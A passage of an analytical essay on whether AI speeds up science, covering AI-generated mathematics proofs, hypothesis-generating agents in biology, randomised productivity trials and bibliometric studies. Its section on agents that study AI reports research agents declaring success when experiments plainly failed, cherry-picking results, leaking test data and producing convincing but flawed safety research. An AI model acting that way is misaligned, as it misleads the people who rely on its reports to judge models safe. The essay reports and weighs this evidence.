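The model produced the mathematics in one response, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the write-up. All the main ingredients were already in the literature. For example, mathematicians had used similar sequences of number systems to build codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number system keep growing in this problem. Alon and colleagues quote a line from the reasoning that led the model to this step: "Number fields deserve a closer look." They also note that most experts probably believed the conjecture, which would have given them little reason to look for a counterexample.

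Like Swanson, the model connected two distant literatures. But it seems to have drawn on what it learned in training, and most of the difficulty was in making the connection work, so the result should be credited to reasoning. People checked the proof, simplified it and built on it. Will Sawin, for instance, saw that one prime was enough where the model had used several. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. This is good evidence of a higher discovery rate, because other people's research moved forward too.

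### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at its commercial rates. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so this release partly addresses Tao's complaint.

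The figure of 372 includes partial progress. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems posed, which is a very high rate for open problems in mathematics.

Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts used the same amount, the whole project would have taken about 12,000 hours, or 51 hours per full solution, which is still very little compared with the years that mathematicians spend on such problems.

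One of the best results took much more computing than average. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, puts all the important zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width between that line and the line where the real part is 1. The model proved in 199 pages that no zeros have real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The proof has a Lean version, whose formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so people can easily check that it matches the claimed result.

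OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Other papers in the release also depend on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers. Complete Lean proofs, which 42 percent of the results had, are especially valuable when one unread paper builds on another.

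Leech and colleagues note that only ten of these results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much searching went into most of them. Search alone could have solved a problem only if someone had already published the answer, as with Problem 333. Answers that had been published and forgotten are unlikely to explain much of the list, because it includes some of the most closely watched problems in mathematics. The release therefore shows a gain in new theorems as well as papers.

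### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Discoveries in biology are harder to confirm because a computer can't check them. On 19 May 2026 Nature published papers on two agent systems that had proposed hypotheses for laboratories to test. One was Google's Co-Scientist, whose agents debate and rank hypotheses in a tournament. The other was Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse.

Co-Scientist's best-known result is about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London had found in the laboratory, but not yet published, how the same cf-PICIs get into such different species. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell and attaches it to tails from various phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating scientific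 discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system was given minimal background information and took two days to rank this explanation first.

There is dispute over how much of the answer was already in print. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the Imperial group about cf-PICIs taking tails from phages. At the time of that paper, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, told the magazine that all the pieces had already appeared in different places and that the system had put them together.

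On this account, Co-Scientist took a short but useful step and found most of what it needed in the literature. It may even have benefited from not sharing the researchers' assumption about where the tails came from. But comparing the system's two days with the researchers' several years is misleading, because they spent much of that time on experiments. Even with the hypothesis on the first day, they would still have had to test it. Having it then might have spared them some wrong turns, but only if they had believed it over the system's other suggestions.

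### Drugs for livers and leukaemia

Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of protein to target in liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and drugs that act on them. No one had yet tested these suggestions. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tried the drugs on small clumps of human liver tissue, and two of the three reduced scarring without harming the cells. He also tested two drugs he had picked himself, and neither worked.

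The comparison is fair but very small. If the two drugs that worked had fallen at random among the five, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time. An outside researcher also told New Scientist that these drugs were already known to act against fibrosis, so the idea was less surprising than it sounds. Vorinostat, one of the drugs, is already approved for cancer, which could make it easier to try in patients.

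Oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia and chose five to test on cancer cells. Three worked, but these already had some evidence behind them. In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this disease. Experts picked three, and one, called KIRA6, worked. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to produce half of the maximum effect in each type of cell, so lower numbers mean that the cells are more sensitive.

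| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-cancerous comparison) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the non-cancerous cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed more KIRA6 than the non-cancerous cells, about five times as much for one and ten times for the other, so a dose that killed them would probably harm healthy cells first. KIRA6 might suit one kind of leukaemia, which makes it a reasonable lead, but it is still a long way from a treatment.

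The leukaemia experiments also had no comparison group of drugs that experts chose without the system or drugs picked at random, so we cannot tell whether one success in three is good. The experiments do not show that the work went faster either, because oncologists still had to select the drugs and laboratories had to test them.

### Robin and Kosmos

Robin took on more of the research. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, it proposed helping a layer of retinal cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and chose what to try next. It identified ripasudil, a drug already used clinically for another purpose, which worked in cell experiments, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*. A follow-up experiment that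 Robin proposed suggested the gene ABCA1 as a possible new target.

Human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it isn't a replication. As Nature Asia notes, the treatment would still need preclinical and clinical trials. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so a similar system may be able to do more today.

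Kosmos, from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, works for up to 12 hours on a scientist's dataset and question. In a typical run it reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. *Kosmos* (2025) presents seven discoveries. Three of them match findings that other scientists had already made but that Kosmos hadn't seen during the run.

Experts marked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports as supported or refuted, and judged 79 percent to be accurate overall. Accuracy was about 86 percent for data analysis, 82 percent for claims about the literature and only 58 percent for interpretations that combined the two. The 58 percent figure is the most relevant, because a discovery usually depends on an interpretation. Scientists who had worked with Kosmos estimated that a long run did the equivalent of six months of their own research, but nobody tested this by timing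 them on the same work.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) describes a separate audit of three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. The auditors compared each hypothesis with a baseline of randomly chosen genes, because thousands of genes vary together in a tumour and almost any set of 12 may predict survival to some extent. A proposed link between a gene called CDO1 and the strength of the radiation response passed this test. Another hypothesis did no better than random genes. The third, a 12-gene signature for predicting how patients do after treatment, worked modestly but fell short of the auditors' threshold. All three had come with a fluent biological explanation, so the explanations did not help distinguish the stronger hypotheses from the weaker ones.

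### Agents that study AI

AI research suits agents because many experiments need only a computer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures, and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

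Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and their methods did worse than the agents'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But the researchers' methods were "one-shot", while the agents' score comes from their strongest methods, so the comparison mixes the quality of the ideas with the amount of trial and error. That matters little to a developer who only wants the problem fixed, since agents can run many more trials than people can, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether agents have better ideas. Here, fast feedback from the benchmarks seems to have contributed more than literature search.

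Agents have been less impressive where no benchmark measures progress. Nature reported on 13 August 2026 that researchers were unimpressed by an agent's extensions of their published papers. The two findings are compatible because a drop in a model's rate of deception can be measured, whereas the value of an extension depends on whether its question was worth asking.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much of the work needed to make AI safe is hard to supervise, so even agents that are trying to help could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then wrongly conclude that their next model was safe.

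Some evidence suggests that agent-written papers do hide such errors. *The more you automate, the less you see* tests two open-source systems that go from an idea to a finished paper, and finds several of the four problems it looks for: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. For example, if a system tries 20 versions of a method and reports only the one that scores highest on the test data, the paper may look fine because readers don't see the other 19. Auditors caught far more of these problems when they had the system's logs and code than when they had only the paper.

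Many attempts never produce a paper. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra describe four attempts to run a machine-learning project from start to finish with a chain of agents. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at an experimental conference for papers with AI systems as first authors. One recurring fault was that the agents declared success when the experiment had plainly failed.

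## Do scientists work faster with AI?

OpenAI could give its model 4,000 well-defined mathematics problems and wait for proofs. Most research is less well defined, so scientists tend to use AI for parts of a project, such as reading, coding and analysing data. Measuring whether this saves time requires comparing the hours they take with AI to the hours they would have taken without it.

It is easy to get the comparison between working with and without AI wrong, because people use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who uses AI, or which tasks they use it on. Researchers have run only a few such trials on research work, mostly with tools that are now old.

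### Randomised trials of research tasks

The table includes the Japanese trial of data extraction and the trial of ChatGPT in reproducing social science papers, both described earlier.

| Task | Participants | AI tool | Speed with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from medical papers | 5 experienced reviewers | o3 | 7 minutes less per paper, but chance could explain it | No errors with or without AI |
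| Reproducing published results | 288 researchers in 103 teams | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | No measurable gain | Assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors |
| Business analysis and writing | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | 25% faster on suitable tasks | Higher on suitable tasks, lower on an unsuitable one |
| Biology laboratory work | 153 beginners | Models from mid-2025 | Main measure was completion, not time | About the same completion rate |

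The consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group in 2023. They weren't scientists, but their work resembles the desk work of research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises the results. When tasks were within the model's ability, consultants with AI also completed 12 percent more of them, and the quality of their work was about 30 percent higher. On a task just beyond its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A scientist often can't tell in advance which kind of task she has, so a trial that measured only speed could make AI look more useful than it is.

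The laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though this difference could have been due to chance. The trial provides little evidence about professional biologists, who already know the techniques and might save time on planning instead.

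None of these trials gave people a research agent from 2026, so they can't tell us how much today's agents help.

### METR's trials of software developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done the most careful work on whether AI saves people time. Its trials cover programming, which is a large part of many scientists' work.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer, according to a later update on the study (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

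The slowdown no longer applies because the tools have improved so much. But I think the gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and their measured speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both results are compatible with no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by then, and that the trial had become a bad way to measure the savings.

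The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts her total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37 percent. If she leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10 percent.

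Other problems were harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they weren't sure how many hours to report. Some did not finish all the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none. Some said the quality of the finished work differed, for example in how many tests they wrote.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examined whether AI sped up some tasks or developers more than the average. The overall speedup was 6 percent. It was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and the highest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25 percent. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, but nobody in the data came close to working twice as fast. The analysis can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

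By November 2026, METR had a study design that didn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new examples). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

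This design also accounts for quality, because it measures the time needed to reach the same result. But it was a pilot on a single task, and a script's running time can be measured immediately, unlike many research results. It also compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI. Still, if a newer model nearly halves the time on some research tasks, trials of GPT-4 are a poor guide to what scientists can do with AI now.

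### Other comparisons of people and teams

Tests on narrow tasks can be quite favourable to AI. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research coordinators, who run the day-to-day work of medical trials, extracted information from trial protocols. They were substantially faster with AI, and their answers were more accurate and complete by about half a standard deviation. Most coordinators preferred working with the AI. This task suits AI well because the answer is in the document and a person can look it up.

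When AI saves one person time, the whole team doesn't always work faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes in firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period in firms that hadn't yet. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review each change to the code, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. A study that timed only the programmers would have missed this extra work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar gap between how much code developers write and how much new software they release.

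METR's staff tried to measure progress across a whole research organisation by spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

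This is closer to a measure of progress than hours saved on a task. However, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate dropped to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR also couldn't compare Anthropic with an equivalent company working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

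### What users do and what they report

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) is subtitled "From biology to black holes, ChatGPT is accelerating research". Its main evidence is a count of messages. OpenAI searched a random sample of conversations for research-oriented questions in mathematics and the hard sciences that would take graduate-level knowledge to answer. Weekly messages of this kind grew from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025, and about 1.3 million people a week were sending them.

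These people used ChatGPT mostly for coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review. They sent about 3.5 times as many messages as typical users, and nearly 12 times as many about coding.

The figures are good evidence that many people find ChatGPT useful for technical work, but they don't measure how much time anyone saved. A physicist who has to correct the model nine times sends more messages than one who gets the right answer at once. The 1.3 million users also aren't all scientists, since students and engineers ask advanced questions too. On average, each user sent only six or seven such messages a week, which suggests that many were occasional users.

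Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work was with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be true. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour instead of two days. She finished that task many times faster, but without AI she wouldn't have spent two days on it, because the dashboard wasn't very important to the project.

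Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. But respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, which is the same direction of change that METR's trials found.

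The wording of a survey question can also affect the speedup people report. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes 13 scientists who used an AI assistant to write a climate assessment and then estimated "the speedup provided by the AI assistant". They could choose from four levels of speedup, from "2x–3x" to more than ten times, but only one option for a slowdown. They also had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, because none of them had tried doing it that way.

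AI sometimes helps scientists by finding problems that take them extra time to fix. Authors submitting to two computer science conferences in 2026, STOC and ICML, could get feedback on their drafts from a Google tool. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* reports that 92.1 percent of participants found it helpful, and that 35.4 percent of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Those authors spent longer on their papers, but the extra time was probably worthwhile.

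### How six months of work fits into a day

The largest estimates come from companies that sell research agents. Edison Scientific, for example, says its agent Kosmos can do six months of work in one day. That figure is based on seven academic groups' estimates of how long a run's findings would have taken them.

Kosmos's developers also made a separate estimate by counting what the system did. *Kosmos* assumes that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours for a data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. For an average run, that gives roughly:

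- 1,500 papers × 15 minutes = 375 hours
- 166 analyses × 2 hours = 332 hours
- 707 hours ÷ 174 = 4.1 months

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a person would have approached the problem the same way. An expert already knows much of the literature and would skip most of the 1,500 papers. If she could have reached the same findings by reading 150 papers and running 40 analyses, the run replaced about 118 hours of work, or three weeks full-time.

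The estimate also leaves out the time needed to check the results. About a fifth of the statements that experts checked in Kosmos's reports were wrong, and users have to find out which ones. The estimate covers only the runs the developers chose to describe, so runs that led nowhere don't lower the average.

Researchers can make a better estimate from records of real work. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

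time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent with AI

METR used a language model to estimate, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. It measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time to time spent with AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

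Suppose a researcher types messages in 12 of these windows, or 2 hours in total, and the model estimates that an engineer would have needed 10 hours to produce the result. Her speedup factor is 5. But if she then spends 2 more hours reading and testing the code without typing anything, her real factor is 2.5. If she drops the project a week later, she has saved no time, though the transcript will still look like a success.

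METR's method accounts for some failures. If the user rejects the output, the estimated time without AI is zero, while the minutes she spent typing still count. But the model processes each transcript separately, so it doesn't detect when someone undoes the work in a later session, and it tends to count a session as successful when the user simply stops. In a small sample of code changes by one staff member, work that wouldn't have happened without AI made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours. METR therefore treats the factors as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become.

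Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used a similar method on 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. But the data contain only changes that the project accepted, so they leave out time spent on rejected ones.

Other evaluations rely on memory for one side of the comparison. In a test of the research tool Dr. Claw, seven PhD-level participants logged their hours as they worked with the tool, but reported afterwards, from memory, how long similar work had taken them without AI. For the experiment stage, *Dr. Claw* (2026) also leaves out the time the models took to run, which is reasonable only if the researcher does something else in the meantime.

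Time spent checking an agent's work reduces the estimated speedup. Suppose a literature review used to take 20 hours and an agent cuts this to 2. If the researcher then spends 6 hours checking the result, or about seven minutes for each of 50 citations, the review takes 8 hours in total, and the speedup falls from 10 times to 2.5 times.

20 − (2 + 6) = 12 hours saved

Her saving drops from 18 hours to 12, and she works 2.5 times as fast instead of ten times. If one review in four is so unreliable that she has to start again by hand, that adds an average of 5 hours per review and cuts the saving to 7 hours. If she writes only two reviews a year, even saving the full 12 hours on each would free up about 1 percent of her working year.

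Scientists can't safely skip checking AI's work yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

Checking also takes longer when the output is new. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports the view of Hoifung Poon, of the drug-discovery company Recursion, that AI's work is relatively easy to verify when it takes over tedious tasks people know how to do, such as searching records. If AI suggests a mechanism nobody had considered, that may need further analysis and replication.

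### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which appeared to measure discoveries directly. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company who received an AI tool for designing new materials. The company had supposedly introduced the tool to teams in random order, so the early teams could be compared with those still waiting.

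The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17 percent. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The paper got wide press coverage, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It also said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish details of the review.

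At least three conclusions had rested on this paper. The most important was that AI had increased the number of discoveries in a working laboratory, not just saved its scientists time. Another was that AI widens the gap between strong and weak scientists, because the strong ones are better at judging which suggestions to test. This had attracted attention partly because earlier trials in writing and customer service had found that AI narrowed the gap. A third was that 82 percent of the scientists enjoyed their work less, because the AI had taken over much of the creative part.

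All three claims could still be true, but the paper is not evidence for them. Its numbers still appear in articles and papers that cited it before May 2025, so a person or an agent searching the literature can easily come across them.

### The trial nobody has run

The trial that Toner-Rodgers described still needs to be run. A funder would randomly assign some of several hundred research groups a good research agent and the computing to run it, then follow all the groups for years. Independent laboratories would test the groups' main findings without knowing which groups had the agent. The trial would measure hours, papers and validated findings in the same groups, which would show whether saving time leads to more validated findings.

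In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve researchers worked on tasks with AI for 100 minutes, with no comparison group. The paper recommends that larger studies also measure the time spent on communication, on combining people's work and on verification, and have outsiders assess the quality of the research. Without these measures, researchers could count work as saved when it had only moved to someone else in the group.

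Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a typical group establishes six findings in three years, with a standard deviation of 4 between groups, and agents raise the average by a quarter, to 7.5. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this, the number of groups in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1.5² ≈ 110

The control groups could also buy an agent themselves. If half of them did and benefited just as much, the difference between the arms would shrink to 0.75 findings, and the trial would need about 450 groups in each arm. METR's experience suggests that banning AI in the control groups wouldn't work, since many would refuse to take part. A funder could instead give one arm a much better agent or a much larger computing budget than the other, as METR did on a small scale with its two models. The trial would then measure the benefit of having better AI rather than of having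 any.

Large randomised experiments with scientists are possible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes one that randomised 34,340 manuscripts in 150 fields to test whether sending authors AI feedback changes what they produce. But it randomised papers rather than research groups, and the feedback came after a draft existed, when most of the research was already done.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a trial that randomly assigns research groups to use AI agents and tracks them until they produce validated findings, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. A funder that already gives out AI credits could start one fairly easily. If more suitable groups apply than it can support, it could choose among them by lottery and track the groups that lose as well as those that win.

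## Has AI sped up science as a whole?

Until somebody runs a trial like that, the evidence about whole fields has to come from published papers. Researchers can count papers, look for signs of AI in the wording, follow citations and measure how much topics overlap. These methods mostly measure output rather than the rate of discovery.

### How to spot AI in a paper

"AI use" has two meanings in these studies. Some count papers that a language model helped to write, and others count papers that used an AI method, such as a neural network, in the research. A biologist who trains a neural network to sort cell images but writes her paper without a language model is an AI user only in the second sense.

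Researchers detect AI help with writing by taking abstracts from before ChatGPT, having a language model rewrite them, and counting how often each word appears in the two sets. If a word appears in 2 of every 1,000 human abstracts and 30 of every 1,000 rewritten ones, finding it in a new abstract multiplies the odds that a model helped write it by 15. One word proves little, so researchers combine the evidence from the many words in an abstract.

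These clues go out of date. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that "delve" was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, probably because the models changed and authors learned to avoid it.

A bigger problem is that adopters differ from other scientists to begin with. They may be more ambitious, be better funded, or have more half-finished drafts. The detection method also makes them look more productive. If everyone used AI equally and the software flagged a fifth of all papers at random, it would label 20 percent of scientists with one paper as adopters, but 67 percent of those with five (1 − 0.8⁵). The adopters would have more papers on average even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

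### More papers and more polished prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. They counted each author as an AI user from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared the author's output before and after that point with that of similar authors whose abstracts never looked AI-assisted.

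| Preprint server | Main fields | Preprints | Rise in output after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1.2 million | 36% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 221,000 | 53% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 676,000 | 60% |

Comparing authors with their own past removes differences between authors that stay the same over time, but not the effect of a busy spell, when an author writes more papers and is therefore more likely to trigger the detector. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

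The differences between groups of authors are harder to explain as an artefact. After adopting AI, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 percent more papers, depending on the server, compared with 24 to 46 percent more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. We would expect this gap if AI mainly saves time on writing in English, because the people who find that hardest should gain most.

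The team also tested whether good prose is still a sign of good research. They scored each abstract's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

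This removes a shortcut that overloaded reviewers may have relied on, but it doesn't show that AI made the research worse. Authors with weak results may leave more of the writing to the model, so complex prose may partly reflect how much of the abstract the model wrote.

The study found a small shift away from famous papers, contrary to the common fear that AI tools send everybody to the same ones. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing opened 26 percent more books than visitors from Google and chose newer and less cited work. Adopters' reference lists changed in similar ways, though the works they cited were only a few percent less cited.

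The total number of papers in whole fields has changed much less than the output of researchers who adopted AI. Bekkerman and colleagues analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Growth in the number of papers seems to have sped up after 2022 in computer science and physics, but in mathematics it remained marginal outside Asia. The number of biomedical papers jumped in 2023, though this was probably a recovery from the pandemic.

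The two studies are compatible. If a fifth of authors adopted AI and each wrote 36 percent more, the total would rise by about 7 percent. According to *Could AI slow science?* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, the number of papers has been doubling about every 12 years, which is growth of roughly 6 percent a year. AI's effect would then be only slightly more than one ordinary year's growth, spread over several years, and easy to miss in a graph.

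### Busier careers and narrower topics

The largest study of the second kind of AI use, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI methods. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

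Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of AI, again because prolific scientists have more chances to count as AI users. If 0.75 percent of papers were labeled "AI" at random, 7 percent of scientists with ten papers would have at least one labeled paper, compared with 53 percent of scientists with a hundred. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. That comparison reduces the bias, but scientists who become prolific later still have more chances to count as users.

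To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar numbers. They treated each list as a point in space and measured how widely each batch of papers was spread. Batches of AI papers were typically spread 4.63 percent less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers think AI draws people towards problems with plenty of data, where they work in parallel without building on one another's work.

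However, the study's summary makes the broader claim that AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers can cover a narrow range of topics without making science narrower, since scientists might have written them in addition to the papers they would have written anyway. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, may also be more alike than papers in general. Comparing AI papers with those would show whether AI is unusual.

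Bekkerman and colleagues looked for narrowing across whole disciplines and found little they could attribute to language models. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling since well before ChatGPT, as the field converged on deep learning. In biomedicine, most of the apparent narrowing after 2022 came from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions, and disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

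Most of the AI tools in Hao's study are older ones that find patterns in data, such as image classifiers. The study's results for the period since 2023 are preliminary. Research agents, which can also read the literature and suggest questions, might narrow science either more or less than these tools did.

### AlphaFold 2, the best-measured case

Researchers can study AlphaFold 2's effect on science by counting protein structures as well as papers. The Protein Data Bank records each protein structure that experimenters determine, and AlphaFold's predictions can help them interpret their measurements. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) used these records alongside papers, clinical articles and patents in *AI in Science*, a report from the Innovation Growth Lab.

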